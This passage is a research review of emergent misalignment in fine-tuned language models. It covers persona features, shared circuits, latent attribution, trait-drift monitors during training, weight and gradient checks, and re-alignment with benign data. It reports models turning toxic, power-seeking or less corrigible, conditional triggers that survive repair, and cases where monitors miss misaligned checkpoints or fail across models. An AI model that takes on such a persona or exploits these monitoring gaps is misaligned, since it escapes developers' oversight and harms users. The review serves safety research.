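Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of pretraining text that might have produced these features. The models' training data is not public, so they searched one million web documents from an open collection. The documents that activated the features most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic political commentary. This fits the persona explanation, but strong activation on a document doesn't prove that the model learned the feature from similar text.

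The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated each feature. This increased the feature's activation for 21 of 23 features, but it did not produce coherent misalignment. For three of the features, the researchers then cleaned up the documents and paired each with a suitable user request. The highest misalignment rate after this change was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

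The researchers succeeded with a third version, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. The pairs also misaligned Gemma 2, even when they came from documents chosen with Gemma 3's feature.

Strengthening a persona feature is evidently not enough by itself to make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role, and that model-written requests and answers do this efficiently. They do not know whether the format or the machine-written style explains the efficiency. This matters for detection because training a model on dark fiction could strengthen a persona feature without making the model act like a villain when it talks to users.

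The content of the documents mattered, but perhaps less than the researchers claim. Pairs inspired by random documents also caused some misalignment (4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2), compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the selected documents at the same training settings. The researchers attribute most of the effect to content, which is true of Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents account for more than half of it.

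### Choosing a bad character or losing track of characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters, making it worse at keeping them distinct and playing any of them consistently. This damage would be in addition to any switch from an assistant to a villain.

Researchers asked models from four families to play 100 people and fill in a questionnaire about moral values, answering each question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. After training on insecure code it did so in 73%, and after training on secure code in 48%. On the researchers' measure, the consistency of repeated answers to the same question also fell, by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore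 accounts for much of this damage.

In the largest Qwen3 model, the two researchers measured how varied the activations were across 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variation along one direction. PR is 10 when the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and close to 1 when nearly all of it lies along one. Moving every character the same distance toward villainy would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR must come from some other kind of change. In the final layer, training on insecure code lowered PR by 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only about half a percentage point.

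This evidence for collapse is fairly thin because it comes from one training run per dataset, and both fine-tuned versions of that Qwen3 model were badly damaged, with coherence scores of about 50 out of 100, compared with 99 for the original. The questionnaires are stronger evidence against a simple switch to a villain persona. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when they played openly toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when answering as themselves.

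Costa and Vicente accept that both processes may occur together. They also point out that #10 could reflect the model failing to maintain a coherent character, rather than selecting a toxic one. If they are right, a developer who watches only for the toxic persona would miss part of the damage.

Other researchers explain the effect with less emphasis on characters. Vetter and colleagues describe a geometric account by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in which feature directions overlap and harmful data has the greatest effect when its features lie close to toxic ones. Costa and Vicente cite a finding by Li and colleagues (2026) that a prompt's distance from the training data predicts how harmful the answer will be. Models simply told to act evil showed a different pattern. These results are hard to reconcile with a general switch to an evil character that affects all prompts alike.

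### Shared components in three misaligned models

If different harmful datasets bring out the same character, models trained on them may also use some of the same internal mechanisms. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

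For each of three fine-tuned models, researchers took the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers as the misaligned direction. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Three random selections of five heads would almost never have even one in common.

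To test whether the heads affected behaviour, the two researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs during answer generation. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, the average rates were 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. Compared with random heads, the top five therefore made a much smaller difference in the medical model than in the other two.

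These results make it more likely that a warning sign found with one harmful dataset will work for another in the same model. They do not show that the shared mechanism represents a character, since the direction may also capture differences in style or subject. The experiment used only nine test prompts and one small model, and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

### Finding the features behind a particular answer

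Model diffing ranks features by how much they increase, but Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank and its effect when they steered with it. Diffing also requires a closely related model without the misbehaviour, which an outside auditor may not have. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI team members Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) addressed both problems with a method that selects features using only the misaligned model.

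The method starts with prompts to which the model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one. For each answer, the researchers estimate how much less likely it would have been if a given feature had been at its average level. Testing this directly would mean running the model again for each of about two million features. They use an approximation instead:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

L is the model's loss on the answer, and ΔL is the increase in loss from returning the feature to its average level. The vector g is the rate at which the loss changes with the activations, d is the feature's direction, a is the current activations, and ā is their average over many prompts. If each extra unit of a feature lowers the loss by 0.2 and the feature is 3 units above average, returning it to average would raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature gets a high score only if it makes the answer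 more likely and was active on the prompt.

The researchers average this score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and average the result over many pairs. Features that contribute equally to both answers cancel out. The approximation becomes unreliable when the loss does not change at a steady rate, so they still check the best candidates by steering.

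They used 35 pairs of answers to try the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The method's top 100 features included more that affected misalignment than the top 100 from model diffing, and their average effect was larger. The same was true when they used 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

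The same feature increased both misalignment and inappropriate endorsement more than any other feature tested, by 53% and 40% respectively. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it makes a model's answers aggressive and inflammatory. A single internal feature can evidently contribute to two kinds of misbehaviour that seem unrelated.

Latent attribution is better suited to diagnosis than to detection. It can help a developer work out why a model gave a bad answer, but someone has to find the bad answer first.

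### Why GPT-4o was an easy case

Wang and colleagues list four reasons their audit was relatively straightforward. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. Another model could grade it easily, and they had prompts that reliably brought it out. The fine-tuning was brief, so the model's internal representations stayed similar enough for the same SAE to work before and after. Finally, the dataset was narrow and the misbehaviour prominent, so the features responsible were likely to be among those that changed most. A developer who trains a model for months on many tasks would lose most of these advantages.

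The team partly addressed the problem of unknown misbehaviour by repeating the ranking without the test prompts, using only 100 random examples from each of the nine harmful training datasets. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the top 100 features could have noticed them without knowing in advance that the model would become misaligned. The other six of the ten features were much harder to find this way. The highest ranked came 316th, and two were not in the top 1,000.

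This shortcut covers only the ranking. The team still needed the misalignment test to find which features caused harm, and they do not know how well that step would work without it. The shortcut would also be less informative for a developer who trains a model to deceive or intimidate a rival. Toxic features might become more active on that training data simply because the model had learned its task, so the developer would have to measure them on unrelated prompts to see whether the behaviour had spread.

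## Warning signs in a model's activations during training

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. A developer who measures the activations at every checkpoint might notice such a change early enough to stop training or keep an earlier checkpoint. The loss, which training programs already record, is little use for this because it falls whether the model learns good or bad answers. Measuring activations also takes less compute than repeating a behavioural test at every checkpoint, because the model only has to process some prompts.

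### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that represents one character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the direction for evil, they have a model answer questions under instructions to be evil, and again under instructions to be kind or helpful. They then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

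v = h̄(evil) − h̄(helpful)

Anything the two sets of answers share, such as their subject, largely cancels out. A developer needs only a description of the trait, not an SAE, but has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

During training, the developer can then measure how far the model's activations have moved along v. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how closely this movement tracks behaviour. They rebuilt the evil vector in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers per model. They used the movement along this vector to predict the misalignment rate at 468 checkpoints. When a checkpoint with a misalignment rate above 6% was compared with one below 6%, the first had the higher predicted rate 94% of the time.

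Chen and colleagues also use the vectors before training to flag datasets whose answers lie far along a harmful direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes how Chen's team also steers the model along the vector during fine-tuning, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction.

The failure of trait measurements in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' work suggests that flagging datasets in advance is harder than tracking a model that is already changing. A different measurement can at least predict which prompts will draw misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each prompt's activations and the average activations for the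 training prompts. The model's answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to become more harmful after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

That correlation is probably slightly inflated because it comes from the best layer in each model. It is still useful, because a developer can calculate the distances before training and then test the model on the prompts most at risk. The distances do not show whether the dataset will cause serious misalignment.

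Li and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on one direction taken from one misaligned model. They extracted a misalignment direction from Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, after each of several harmful fine-tunes. The directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. A monitor built from a model that gives bad medical advice might therefore miss the effects of training on insecure code.

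### Measuring seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote ten system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's message. Five embodied the trait and five contradicted it. They paired each system prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 prompts of each kind.

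The researchers read the activations in one middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

They calculate the seven directions once, from the original model, and keep them fixed throughout training. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain how a neural network learns. If h̄ₖ is its average activation at checkpoint k, its position on a trait is the projection

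sₖ = h̄ₖ · d

and its drift since the start of training is

Δₖ = (sₖ − s₀) / ‖h̄₀‖

Dividing by the length of the original average activation makes drifts comparable across models, since activations in one model can be about 80 times as large as in another. If a model's position on harmlessness falls from 12 to 9 and its original average activation had a length of 30, its harmlessness drift is −0.1. The seven drifts together form the drift vector.

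One pattern of drift, in which the model becomes less harmless, less helpful and somewhat more power-seeking, accounts for 78.6% of the variation between training runs. But how far a model has moved along this pattern is not enough to identify misalignment. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far but differed in their seven individual drifts, and one had a misalignment rate of 4.0% while the other had 29.2%.

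The monitor therefore uses all seven. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the drift vector. They trained it on checkpoints from four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate is above 6%.

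The researchers chose 6% by comparing thresholds on the calibration data. A threshold of 5% scored almost equally well overall, but its miss rate was about twice as high. They call a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers is above the same 6%. That measurement is rather noisy because it uses 72 questions with one answer each. If the grader can score all 72, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous when at least five answers are misaligned. A checkpoint with a true rate of 10% would be labelled safe about one time in seven.

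Nghiem and colleagues recommend interpreting the seven drifts together. Of the seven, power-seeking contributed the least to the forest's predictions on average. A developer training a model to dominate a rival cannot take a small power-seeking drift as evidence that the model has not become power-seeking.

### How well the monitor detected misalignment

The researchers tested the monitor on three held-out datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation from several professions, and number sequences with sinister associations. They fine-tuned each of the four models three times on each dataset with LoRA, which gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

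They gave several simpler measurements the same task:

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drift on seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main drift pattern | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% to 41.9% | 2.0% to 19.9% |
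| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters, not just the number. When the researchers replaced the seven traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%.

A developer may not need all seven. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same results as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints. But it is hard to know in advance which small set will work. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 of those checkpoints, including every one from Llama, though they seem just as sensible a choice.

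We can learn little from the SAE result about the method OpenAI used. The SAEs in this comparison had 256 features and took a few seconds each to train, whereas the one for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Also, nobody searched the smaller SAEs for features that cause misalignment. The result shows only that a small, quickly trained SAE is a poor substitute for directions chosen with misalignment in mind.

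The gap between the seven-trait monitor and the persona vector is smaller than it looks, because the two rows use different prediction methods. With a random forest instead of linear regression, the persona vector's false alarm rate fell to 8.4%, but it missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints. The seven-trait monitor's results also depend on the method. With gradient-boosted trees, which are closely related to random forests, it missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms at 11.6% of safe ones. The calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer either the random forest or gradient-boosted trees, so a developer following the same procedure could easily have chosen the worse one.

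The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 runs. The first alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Checkpoints were ten training steps apart, and the alarm came an average of 0.4 steps early. The monitor is therefore mainly a way to notice misalignment with little compute when it appears, and it is unlikely to give developers time to prevent it.

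### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

Almost half the checkpoints in the test were dangerous, so nearly all the alarms were real: 213 of 218 for the seven-trait monitor. A company that mostly fine-tunes models on harmless data would see far fewer dangerous checkpoints and a larger share of false alarms. If a share p of checkpoints is dangerous, and the monitor misses a share m of those and flags a share f of the safe ones, then

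share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, and the company monitors 10,000 checkpoints.

| | Seven-trait monitor | Single persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at the 100 dangerous checkpoints | 98 | 96 |
| Alarms at the 9,900 safe checkpoints | 198 | 2,525 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 33% | 4% |

The two monitors catch almost the same number of dangerous checkpoints, but the persona vector produces nearly 13 times as many false alarms. A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still save a lot of work if each alarm only prompts a behavioural test. The company would have to test about 300 checkpoints if it used the seven-trait monitor and about 2,600 if it used the persona vector, instead of all 10,000. Neither alarm alone is enough reason to discard a model.

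The 33% is rough because it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from five events. Nghiem and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for that rate. The share of alarms that are real would be 71% at the low end of that interval and 18% at the high end.

All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the 6% line, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed safe. This is somewhat encouraging, but those 12 runs were an easy case because they all used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. Harmless training can change the activations a great deal.

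### Harmless drift and unfamiliar models

To test the monitor on harmless drift, the researchers took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of its prompts, and fine-tuned the four models on one version or the other. The harmless version caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous one in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still mostly distinguished the two, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

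False alarms are harder to avoid in longer training runs. After the models had trained for 626 steps on Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions, an alarm based only on the main drift pattern flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by recalibrating the alarm on a long harmless run and giving it the step number, so that it could allow for drift that builds up slowly. The revised alarm used the main pattern instead of all seven traits. Its false alarm rate was zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice. One version that kept all seven traits and added the step number flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

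A more serious limitation is that the monitor has to be fitted on models that are already misaligned. The two unseen datasets that caused misalignment both contained bad advice, and so did the medical dataset used for calibration. The researchers later refitted the monitor without any advice datasets. It missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs when the calibration data included the extreme-sports stories. Without those stories, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models.

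Anyone developing a model to deceive an adversary's negotiators would probably have no examples of misaligned models to start with. They would need to deliberately misalign several copies of their model, test them, and calibrate the monitor on the results. Nghiem and colleagues point out that this only has to be done once, since later runs can share the results, but it takes far more resources than any other part of the method.

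Calibration also does not carry over reliably between models. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, but none in the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. After recalibration on that Qwen model's own runs, it still missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the current frontier.

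The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned before the monitored training began, at any threshold the researchers tried. Recalibration did not restore a comparable balance between misses and false alarms. If developers fine-tune in several stages and don't notice that the first stage caused misalignment, a monitor that starts with the second stage may treat the misaligned model as normal.

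### How the training method changes the signs

Most of these results come from LoRA, and full fine-tuning moves the activations much faster. In the trait-space experiments, drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, so the first checkpoint after the start came too late to show the build-up. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA-calibrated monitor to full fine-tuning, it gave no false alarms but missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the miss rate to 8.9%, but they could only find that threshold by looking at the test results.

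With advice data, the two methods moved the models in nearly the same direction, but Drake and Eberstadt found a case in which they did not. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with each method, then asked it the eight original questions. After LoRA at rank 32, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in a version of the model without chat training, and it held over four training runs for each condition. The denominator for these rates includes incoherent answers, so they are slightly lower than rates calculated in the usual way.

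Drake and Eberstadt defined the persona direction as the average difference between the model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. LoRA on insecure code moved the model in this direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved it in the opposite direction (cosine −0.10). LoRA on secure code moved it in neither direction.

They suggest that low-rank LoRA has too few trainable parameters to learn the coding flaws separately, so training strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already has, while full fine-tuning has enough to learn insecure coding as a narrow skill. The effect of LoRA's rank fits this explanation. In one series of runs, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model tended to write more insecure code.

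Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train the same model on bad medical advice, 22% of the answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on insecure code, and Drake and Eberstadt report that this was full fine-tuning too. The effect of rank also differs between experiments. It did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, but in the smaller models that Nghiem and colleagues tested on a different mix of datasets, the average misalignment rate rose from 7% at rank 4 to 29% at rank 128.

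The main lesson for monitoring is to compare a fine-tuned model with one trained the same way on harmless data. Full fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-32B away from the persona direction by about the same amount whether the code was insecure or secure, so a negative reading mostly reflects the training method. Measuring drift back toward the model as it was before chat training would have been even less informative. All four fine-tuned versions of the chat model drifted strongly, including the two trained on secure code, so an alarm based on this measure would have gone off for all of them, although only one was noticeably misaligned.

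### Monitoring weights and gradients

A developer can also look for warning signs in the model's weights. *Watch the Weights* proposes this for open models whose training data is secret. Methods based on activations often need prompts that resemble the training data, and an outside auditor may not know what that data looks like. This is a particular problem for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. The auditor can examine the weights without knowing the trigger.

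The overall size of the weight change is the simplest measurement, but it works badly. In the trait-space comparison, it missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 16.7% of safe ones. Measuring the change separately in each layer reduced these figures to 17.1% and 10.8%. Harmful and harmless training can evidently change the weights by similar amounts.

The direction of the change is more informative. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, 2026) treats behaviours as directions in the weights, which can be added to or subtracted from a model. A developer could in principle check whether training moves the weights in a harmful direction. Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence that this would work, at least for LoRA. They measured how strongly each weight update pointed along the persona direction, compared with a random update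 of the same size. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either.

An even earlier sign may come from the gradient, the list of adjustments to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on a piece of training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how far the first training step would shift Qwen2.5-14B's preference toward a misaligned answer over an aligned one on each of a set of unrelated questions. The calculated shifts predicted which questions would show the largest shifts in preference over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

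This signal is a weak warning of misalignment, though. The first training step on insecure code shifted the preference only about 7% more than a first step on the same code with an educational request, and ordinary chat data shifted it more than either. The prediction mostly reflects how easily the model's answer to each question changes under any training. The models trained on insecure code were no worse in free conversation than those trained on the educational version.

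Gradients may be more useful for identifying which training examples caused the harm. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare each training example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers from the misaligned model. An example scores high if training on it would change the weights in much the same way as training on those answers. A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so they use only the last four blocks of the network and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

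They tested the method on models that other researchers had misaligned with insecure code, using 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples. In a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen coding model, the figure was only 60.4%, where chance is 50%. At that level, a developer who deleted the highest-scoring examples would also lose a lot of good data.

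Computing the scores also requires a misaligned model and examples of its harmful answers, so in this form the method explains damage after it has happened. Reddy and colleagues also used a related version to filter data before training. They removed the 20% of a large instruction dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers from an existing safety dataset. Models trained on the rest largely kept their other abilities and were more resistant to an automated jailbreak, whose success rate fell by up to 22%. That experiment studied how data that looks harmless gradually weakens safety training, and did not test whether the filter would prevent emergent misalignment.

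## Re-aligning a model with a few hundred benign examples

A developer who finds misaligned generalization can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model again on good answers. Wang and colleagues call this emergent re-alignment, because narrow good data improved their model's behaviour about as broadly as narrow bad data had damaged it. Later experiments mostly confirm that it works, but they often used thousands of examples, and some of the repaired models were still worse than the originals.

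### Repairing GPT-4o

To re-align GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, using four examples per step. After 35 steps, the misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

The paper gives the number of examples this took as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four examples each make 140. By any of these counts, the repair needed 2% to 3% as many examples as the harmful training, which used 6,000.

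Some of the wider set of misbehaviours remained above their original level even after 180 steps, or about 720 examples. Training on health advice also reduced insecure coding less than training on secure code did.

That last difference matters because further training could stop the model from writing insecure code, or it could leave that behavior in place and suppress only the misalignment that spread beyond code. Wang's team tentatively suggests that secure code did more to reverse the insecure coding, while health advice mainly suppressed the broader misalignment. This would fit their persona explanation, because good health advice makes a toxic persona less useful for predicting answers but contains nothing that corrects the model's code.

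If a repair only suppresses the misbehaviour, the right prompt or some further training might bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found some misalignment when the prompt contained a trigger, even after training on 10,000 benign examples.

Re-alignment also looks less effective on the harsher worst-of-ten test that Vaugrante and colleagues used. It reduced average harmfulness in their trivia models only from 0.71 to 0.43. Of six models, only the smallest one trained on insecure code became more harmful after re-alignment.

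Wang's team concludes from the speed of the repair that developers should take the most care to ensure that data used near the end of training is correct. A few hundred good examples at that stage can keep the standard test from detecting a problem.

### Choosing the corrective data

Fine-tuning on health advice re-aligned a model that fine-tuning on bad code had misaligned, so the corrective data evidently does not have to resemble the harmful data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this much more widely in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Every prompt had a good answer and a harmful one.

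The researchers trained 12 misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, each on the harmful answers from one of 12 datasets. They then tried to repair each version with the good answers from each dataset, which gave 144 combinations. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They measured the results on 240 separate prompts covering 29 subjects, with four answers to each prompt.

Most combinations brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whatever the subject or task of the corrective data. For example, training on good summaries of sports texts could repair a model that had learned to give harmful medical advice. Misalignment spread more selectively, and was usually strongest on prompts that shared the task of the harmful training data, even when the subject was different.

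The grid is good evidence that re-alignment generalizes broadly, but it does not show that re-alignment needs only a few examples. Each repair used 4,100 examples, the same number as the harmful training and about 29 times as many as the GPT-4o experiment, if that experiment used 140.

Askin and colleagues also repaired models without choosing any corrective answers. They used the original, aligned model as a teacher and the misaligned one as a student. In one version, the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. In another, the student wrote its own answers, and training pushed its probability for each word toward the teacher's. These methods returned Llama and OLMo to close to their original misalignment rates.

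The same methods worked less well in the opposite direction. When misaligned Llama teachers with an average misalignment rate of 52% trained aligned students, the students reached only 30% to 41%. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training makes it easier to return to good behaviour than to leave it. This might also help explain why GPT-4o recovered so quickly. A drawback of the teacher method as a practical repair is that a developer who still has the original model could go back to it instead.

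Neither the grid nor the GPT-4o experiment shows how much of the repair comes from the content of the good answers, because almost any further training might weaken recently learned behavior. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested this by comparing corrective data with ordinary chat. Epifano misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training it on a mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then trained it for 107 more steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The chat answers were about as long as the corrected ones, so the amount of text alone would not explain a difference in results between those two sets.

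| Further training | Misalignment rate | Quality of medical answers (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

Training on ordinary chat removed nearly half of the misalignment, so some of the benefit in other re-alignment experiments probably comes from further benign training of any kind. Training on correct medical answers removed far more in the same number of steps. The answers worked almost equally well whether the questions came from the harmful dataset or were new, which helps a developer who no longer has that dataset.

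Even the best repair was incomplete. The original Qwen model had a misalignment rate of 0.45% on these questions, about a fifth of the repaired model's rate, and its medical answers scored 85.5. Epifano trained a very small LoRA adapter, at rank 1 in a single layer, and repeated each condition only three times. The experiment did not test whether the misalignment would reappear in response to a trigger or after more training.

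### Correcting harmful data instead of deleting it

A developer who finds the harmful examples before training can avoid having to repair the model later. Epifano found that correcting these examples works better than deleting them. The medical dataset contained 6,849 harmful examples and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano took a random share of the harmful examples and either deleted them or corrected their answers, then trained the model from the start. With no changes to the data, the misalignment rate was 28.5%.

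| Share of harmful examples changed | Rate after deletion | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be chance, but the other two are hard to explain by variation between training runs. Correcting 25% of the harmful examples also did better than deleting them, by 5.1 percentage points in a Gemma model trained on the same medical data and by 14.9 points in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

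Dilution might be part of the explanation. Every run had the same number of steps, so the model saw each remaining harmful example slightly more often after a deletion. The dataset is 43% harmful after a quarter of the harmful examples are deleted, but 37.5% harmful if the same quarter are corrected instead.

But dilution cannot be the whole explanation. In another condition, Epifano replaced the deleted examples with human answers from online forums about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The harmful share was again 37.5%, but the misalignment rate was 26.3%, about the same as after deletion alone. With correct answers to new medical questions instead, the rate was 23.1%, still above the 19.5% from correcting the answers to the original questions. That last gap is uncertain, because it was statistically clear in one set of three runs but not in a second set.

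The content of the replacements seems to matter more than their tone. When a language model reworded 10% of the harmful answers but kept the bad advice, the misalignment rate did not fall. When a language model rewrote the forum answers, the rate was 21.8%, lower than with the human originals. Telling that model to be careful and honest and to avoid harm made no measurable difference.

Having a language model pick the worst answers was also the best way to choose which examples to correct, and it took little compute. With 685 corrections, this gave a misalignment rate of 22.3%. When Epifano instead used a method that traces misbehaviour back to training examples, the rate was 25.1%, and scoring the data alone took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

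All this applies only if the developer regards the harmful answers as mistakes. A developer who wants the model to learn them would lose that behaviour by correcting them.

### Answer length and repeated misalignment

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a superficial difference between good and bad data can make re-alignment look stronger than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. In a second sequence, they started with the safe advice. Both datasets contained answers to the same 6,000 questions, and GPT-4o wrote the safe answers. They measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of the eight original questions.

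At first, the results looked even better than those for GPT-4o. The misalignment rate fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned when the researchers trained it on the risky advice again.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they repeated the experiment with new safe answers of about the same length. This time the repaired model became misaligned again when it was trained on the risky advice again, which showed that the earlier immunity had been an artefact of the data.

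The paper is less clear about the repair itself. According to the abstract, rapid re-alignment "largely" disappeared once the lengths matched. But the caption to the graph of the length-matched runs reports "re-alignment soon after data normalization", and the discussion describes repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment. Most plausibly, safe answers of normal length still repaired the model, but more slowly. The text gives no misalignment rates for these runs, so the slowdown is hard to estimate, and the figure of 40 is not a reliable estimate of how many examples a repair needs.

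Rao and colleagues do not establish why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more words to learn from, so 40 of them provide more training than 40 short ones. The model might also have learned to associate the risky advice with short answers. If so, training it to write longer answers would make the bad behaviour less likely without correcting it.

The other experiments vary in how exposed they are to this problem. In Epifano's study, the corrected answers had to stay within 25% of the length of the harmful ones, and training on them still reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, so length cannot explain re-alignment in general. The GPT-4o result is harder to judge, especially for health advice, because prose differs from code in many ways besides correctness. A fairer test would include harmless prose that gives no advice.

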